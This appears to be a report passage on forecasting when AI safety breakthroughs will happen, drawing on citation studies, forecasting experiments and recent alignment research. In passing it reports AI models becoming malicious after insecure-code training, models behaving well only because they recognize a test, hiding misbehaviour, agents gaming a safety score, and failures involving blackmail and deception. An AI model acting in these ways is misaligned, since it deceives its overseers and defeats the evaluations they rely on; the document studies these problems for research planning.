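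Most research turned out to be predictable. When given a real combination of keywords from the following year and a random one, the model identified the real one at least 95% of the time. But biomedical papers with the most unusual mix of both keywords and journals were about five times as likely as a random paper to be among the most cited tenth of their year. That gives them about a 50% chance, which is apparently what Shi and Evans mean when they write that improbability predicts up to half of outsized success in biomedicine. It doesn't mean that half of all breakthroughs come from surprising work. For patents, the most unusual combinations only doubled the chance.

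Surprising work most often succeeded when researchers from one field solved a problem for readers in a distant one. This somewhat supports Wentworth's plan to recruit physicists into alignment. However, the data include only published work, so they leave out strange ideas that failed completely. Citations also measure attention, which isn't the same as value.

The age of the science a patent cites also helps predict whether it becomes a breakthrough. *Relying on recent and temporally dispersed science predicts breakthrough inventions* (Ke, Teng and Min, 2024) examined 3.7 million American patents and counted the most cited 5% in each field and year as hits. Among patents that cite scientific papers, those citing newer papers than average had 25% higher odds of being a hit, and those whose cited papers varied more than average in age had 32% higher odds. If a patent with neither trait had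 a 10% chance of being a hit, a similar patent with recent sources would have about a 12% chance, and one with both traits about 15%. The advantage of patents with both traits over those with neither has shrunk since the 1970s.

These findings could help a funder choose between proposals, but they don't predict when a breakthrough will happen. Researchers could combine new and old ideas in surprising ways every year for fifty years before one of the combinations solved alignment.

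### Which papers will matter

Early reactions to a paper help predict its later use. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*, used two years of citations to predict whether a clinical trial or guideline would ever cite a paper. They were right 84% of the time, but scored only 0.56 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed papers against false alarms. *Deep forecasting of translational impact in medical research* found that models given titles, abstracts and other details predicted a paper's use in patents, guidelines and policy better than citations did.

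A tool like this might help safety researchers notice an insight that still performs worse than existing methods, as early planes did compared with ocean liners, but only after someone has written the paper.

### When a field will move

A team at America's National Institutes of Health has made the most direct attempt to predict when breakthroughs will happen. *Prediction of transformative breakthroughs in biomedical research* (Davis, Busse and colleagues, 2025) reports a citation pattern that identifies promising topics up to twelve years before a breakthrough. According to Willis, in *Making Our Own Luck*, the team sorted about 18 million papers into roughly 50,000 topics, chose 21 that had led to famous breakthroughs, and rebuilt the map of topics as it would have looked in each earlier year. Before each breakthrough, a new topic had grown quickly, drawn in papers from other topics and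 become influential. This pattern appeared five years ahead on average.

The team then looked for the same pattern in data from 1994 to 1997 and found 18 cases. They could trace 17 of them to a breakthrough, including super-resolution microscopy and the sequencing of the human genome. One apparent false alarm was the family of painkillers that includes Vioxx, which its maker withdrew because of heart risks. However, the researchers decided what counted as a breakthrough after they knew how each topic had turned out. The result also doesn't show how many breakthroughs occurred without the pattern.

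The history of the hormone leptin shows the limits of this signal. Scientists noticed a strain of unusually fat mice around 1950 and suspected that something in the blood controlled appetite. Jeffrey Friedman's group identified the gene responsible in 1994, and three papers the next year showed that it made a hormone. The signal appeared in 1996, after other scientists had rushed into the topic. It correctly indicated that leptin would become important, but it gave no warning of the discovery itself in the more than forty years after scientists noticed the mice.

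Drug forecasts have the same limit. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* predicted 80% of its target drugs in advance, and 65% at least eight years before approval. A drug needs years of trials after its discovery, so much of that lead time comes from the known length of the remaining work.

Success rates also need a comparison with chance. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, tested a company's detector that lists twenty biomedical topics a year. A topic succeeds if its yearly paper count triples within three years and reaches 100. Of the detector's 120 picks, 85 succeeded. Random picks from all topics would have had about 2 successes, but random picks from the detector's shortlist would have had about 27, so much of its apparent skill lay in the shortlist. Gracia also developed the detector knowing how the topics had turned out. Real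 tests will come in 2029 and 2030, when Gracia opens lists whose digital fingerprints are already public, so nobody can change them unnoticed.

Gracia's review of earlier work found only one team, Khanbayov and Kurban, that had fixed its criteria in advance and later tested them on new data. Of the topics they flagged, 27% emerged, compared with 13.5% of all topics, and they flagged 63% of the topics that emerged. Their method doubled the chance of being right, which is useful but far short of 17 out of 18.

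### Breakthroughs that several groups make at once

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a decisive insight may depend less on one exceptional person than famous stories imply. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that several people tend to make the same discovery independently because existing knowledge makes it ready to be found. In the usual mathematical version of this idea, many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery. If the average is one discoverer per idea, exactly two people find it 18% of the time, and five or more do so only 0.4% of the time.

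Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, studied 12,564 influential papers that had displaced the older work they built on, which means that later researchers tended to cite the new paper without the old one. They grouped papers that had displaced the same work. In 1953, for example, James Watson and Francis Crick replaced a mistaken three-strand model of DNA with the double helix, and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling separately rejected the same model. The study found more large groups than would be expected if discoveries were independent, which suggests that a problem attracts many researchers once it becomes solvable.

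Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But their data include only discoveries that somebody made, so they can't show how long those conditions take to arise in a field. Two papers can also displace the same work without making the same discovery.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) explains why such cases are easy to miss. The standard disruptiveness index runs from 1, when later papers cite a work but none of its sources, to −1, when they always cite both the work and its sources. If two groups make the same discovery and one paper cites the other, that citation alone can lower the citing paper's score from 1 to −1. Kim and colleagues instead place 55 million papers on a map and measure how far the work that follows each paper lies from the work that came before it.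 The ten landmark papers on which the two measures disagreed most were all simultaneous breakthroughs, some by rival groups and others by authors who had split one discovery between two papers.

If safety follows this pattern, losing one gifted researcher would rarely delay an insight by decades. This fits Soares's picture of a lone thinker withdrawing for years less well than it fits the idea that small improvements lay foundations. But both methods rely on citations that accumulate later, so they can identify twin discoveries only in hindsight.

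### How well people and AI forecast results

Experts might see an advance coming before it shows up in publications. Wen, Si and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), using 45 pairs of ideas from language research, including alignment. Groups of five researchers read descriptions of both ideas and voted on which had worked better in experiments. They got 22 of the 45 right, about what guessing would give. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons, with a tool for finding related papers, got 29 right. The difference could be luck, but the system also got 77% right on a larger set of 1,585 pairs.

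Social scientists do somewhat better at forecasting results in their own field. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 forecasts and found that the average forecast was quite informative but overestimated effect sizes. Expertise in the particular field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. When experts predicted whether published studies would replicate, they were right 66% of the time in surveys and 73% in prediction markets, according to *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022).

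In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading AI models to predict how much 269 changes to machine-learning programs would help or hurt. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in results. Every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted an improvement of 1.2.

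Some of that is unavoidable, because a forecaster who can't tell which of ten promising ideas will produce a large gain should predict a moderate gain for each, and will then underestimate the best one. In fact, the fitted figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one unit, the real gain averaged about 0.8. Even a good forecaster will therefore usually predict only a modest improvement when a jump is coming.

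Records of past experiments help models forecast research results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 past experiments and found that models predicted new results better after learning from real ones. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past comparisons between ideas could forecast better than much larger models. Safety teams could build a similar record if they keep the failures too.

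But AI may also make old records a poor guide to how fast research will move. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI models and human experts designed experiments for another AI to carry out. Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's result with less than half the computing time, and since December 2025 this advantage has doubled about every three months for leading models. The tasks were easy to check, so five years' warning in human biomedicine might correspond to months of warning in the parts of safety research that also have quick, reliable feedback.

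### A cluster of recent advances

Yin and Wang found that records come in bursts, and the NIH signal is also a burst, so several safety advances close together are a reason to expect more. Judging by biomedicine, the warning could come years ahead. But as with leptin, someone may already have had the insight by the time the burst appears, and the advances still to come may be its consequences.

A burst of papers on one topic can be a misleading sign of progress, as the rush into sparse autoencoders was. Once funders reward popular topics, researchers can relabel their work to fit, and AI agents can produce papers faster than anyone can read them. Counting only results that another team has confirmed would make this sign harder to fake.

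Alignment training and interpretability are advancing in a burst in late 2026, with new ways to teach models the reasons behind rules and to read their internal activity. The theory that Wentworth and Soares consider central has had no such burst, because too few people work on it.

### Independent groups with the same result

When separate groups find the same thing, it is less likely to be a fluke, and other researchers probably have what they need to build on it. The clearest recent example is the discovery in early 2025 that training a model on insecure code can make it generally malicious. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of the discoverers, recalls that people in a small survey had not expected it. OpenAI and Anthropic then found the effect in models that reason before answering, and Anthropic found it in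 training much closer to how it trains its own models. By mid-2026 some of Anthropic's internal models, which it had trained to answer every request, also turned out to be somewhat malicious. So although researchers had no warning of the discovery, it alerted them to a real problem more than a year ahead.

Among remedies, a possible example is inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behavior during training so that the model learns to show it only when asked. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this only on models that learned by imitating examples, not in reinforcement learning. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a second 2025 study of the method, by Wichers and colleagues, and reports that in several harmful setups such prompts often failed to bring out the behavior.

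Two papers published in the same year don't prove that their authors worked independently. Agreement between AI agents is even weaker evidence of independence, since the agents tend to choose the same techniques. By late 2026, research groups had convincingly confirmed each other's work on how alignment fails, but they had confirmed work on how to fix it less convincingly.

### Survival on unseen tests and production models

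A method that works on tests its inventors never saw, and then on a model people use, has passed the points where most methods fail. Learning from human feedback gave an early sign of this kind when it spread from robots and games to short texts, more than two years before InstructGPT. Someone following that spread could have expected a useful product, but could not have predicted its date. With AI agents running the experiments, the time between such a sign and a product could now be much shorter.

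Developers can make this sign less reliable by trying many methods and reporting only the one that happened to transfer. They can also learn what an "unseen" test contains, and a model may behave well only because it recognizes the test. An outside group could prevent some of this by choosing the tests and publishing the tests' digital fingerprints before developers submit a method, as Gracia did with lists of topics.

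Results so far are mixed but better than a year ago. Anthropic's advice training carried over to new tests, and so did its AI agents' remedies for known failures. But an earlier method from its agents did not clearly improve a production model.

### A trustworthy score for a problem that had none

Anthropic's agents needed only days to make great progress on training strong models with weak teachers, because they had a clear measure of success. If researchers found an equally clear measure for work that people can't check, progress there could be just as fast. Planners might have only days or weeks of warning once the measure appears, so they should watch the efforts to build one, which take longer and are easier to see.

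In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure, especially if models hide misbehavior. They want companies to track how fast AI is automating each kind of research. That would show whether safety is falling behind, but it wouldn't provide the missing measure of safety progress.

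A bad score is worse than none, because thousands of agents could optimize for it and create a false appearance of a jump in safety. Before anyone relies on a new score, separate teams should try to cheat it, and it should predict problems that users later report. By late 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had taken a step in this direction by building a test that models couldn't reliably tell from real use. There is still no comparable measure for the "fuzzy" tasks that Leike's colleagues failed at or for safety arguments too complex for people to judge.

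### Movement in expert forecasts

Researchers often know about results before they publish them, so a sudden change in their forecasts could give some warning. Fermi's late change of mind about the chain reaction suggests that the warning would come months ahead rather than years. The studies of forecasting support using the average forecast of many people, including good forecasters from outside the field, and ignoring how confident each of them sounds.

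Forecasts can also move together because forecasters are reacting to the same new model. Employees have a financial interest in optimism, and people who announce a change of mind may not be typical. The best remedy is to ask a fixed group the same precise question every few months and score the answers later. Greenblatt's forecast about overselling and cheating, which included a date and a probability, is a good template for such questions.

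In early 2026 several prominent researchers said they had become more hopeful, some by a lot, while others said they had become less hopeful. These individual statements can't show how much the typical researcher's view has changed.

### Telling steady progress from a coming jump

The same sign can point to steady progress, a jump or a stall, depending on its details.

| Sign | Steady progress | A jump may be coming | A stall |
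|---|---|---|---|
| Recent advances | Many small gains with known methods | Newcomers from other fields rush to one new idea | More attempts but no new records |
| Independent groups | They confirm each other's small gains | They reach the same new idea from different starting points | They can't reproduce reported gains |
| Unseen tests and production | Each method carries over slightly better than the last | A method works where all others had failed | Gains disappear outside the laboratory |
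| Scores | Existing scores keep improving | A hard problem gets its first trustworthy score | People find a way to cheat each new score |
| Expert forecasts | The expected date stays about the same | The date moves years closer within months | The date moves back a year every year |

Of the signs in the table, a trustworthy score for a hard problem would best distinguish steady progress from a coming jump, because violation rates could fall in either case. A stall is harder to recognize, because long gaps between records are normal even when all progress is incremental, and it is hard to tell whether researchers are stuck or have stopped trying. A planner should suspect a stall when researchers make many more attempts, using varied approaches, and still can't improve results on new tests.

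In late 2026, progress on known failures such as blackmail and deception looks closest to steady. Progress on work that people can't check is closer to a stall, although few teams have tried it for long.

None of these signs justifies a large change in a forecast by itself. Suppose someone gives a decisive safety advance a 10% chance within three years, and a sign is as informative as Khanbayov and Kurban's criteria. Seeing the sign should raise the chance to about 21%, and not seeing it should lower it to about 5%. That change is enough to justify redirecting some research money, but a developer who released a model because of the sign would be wrong about four times in five.
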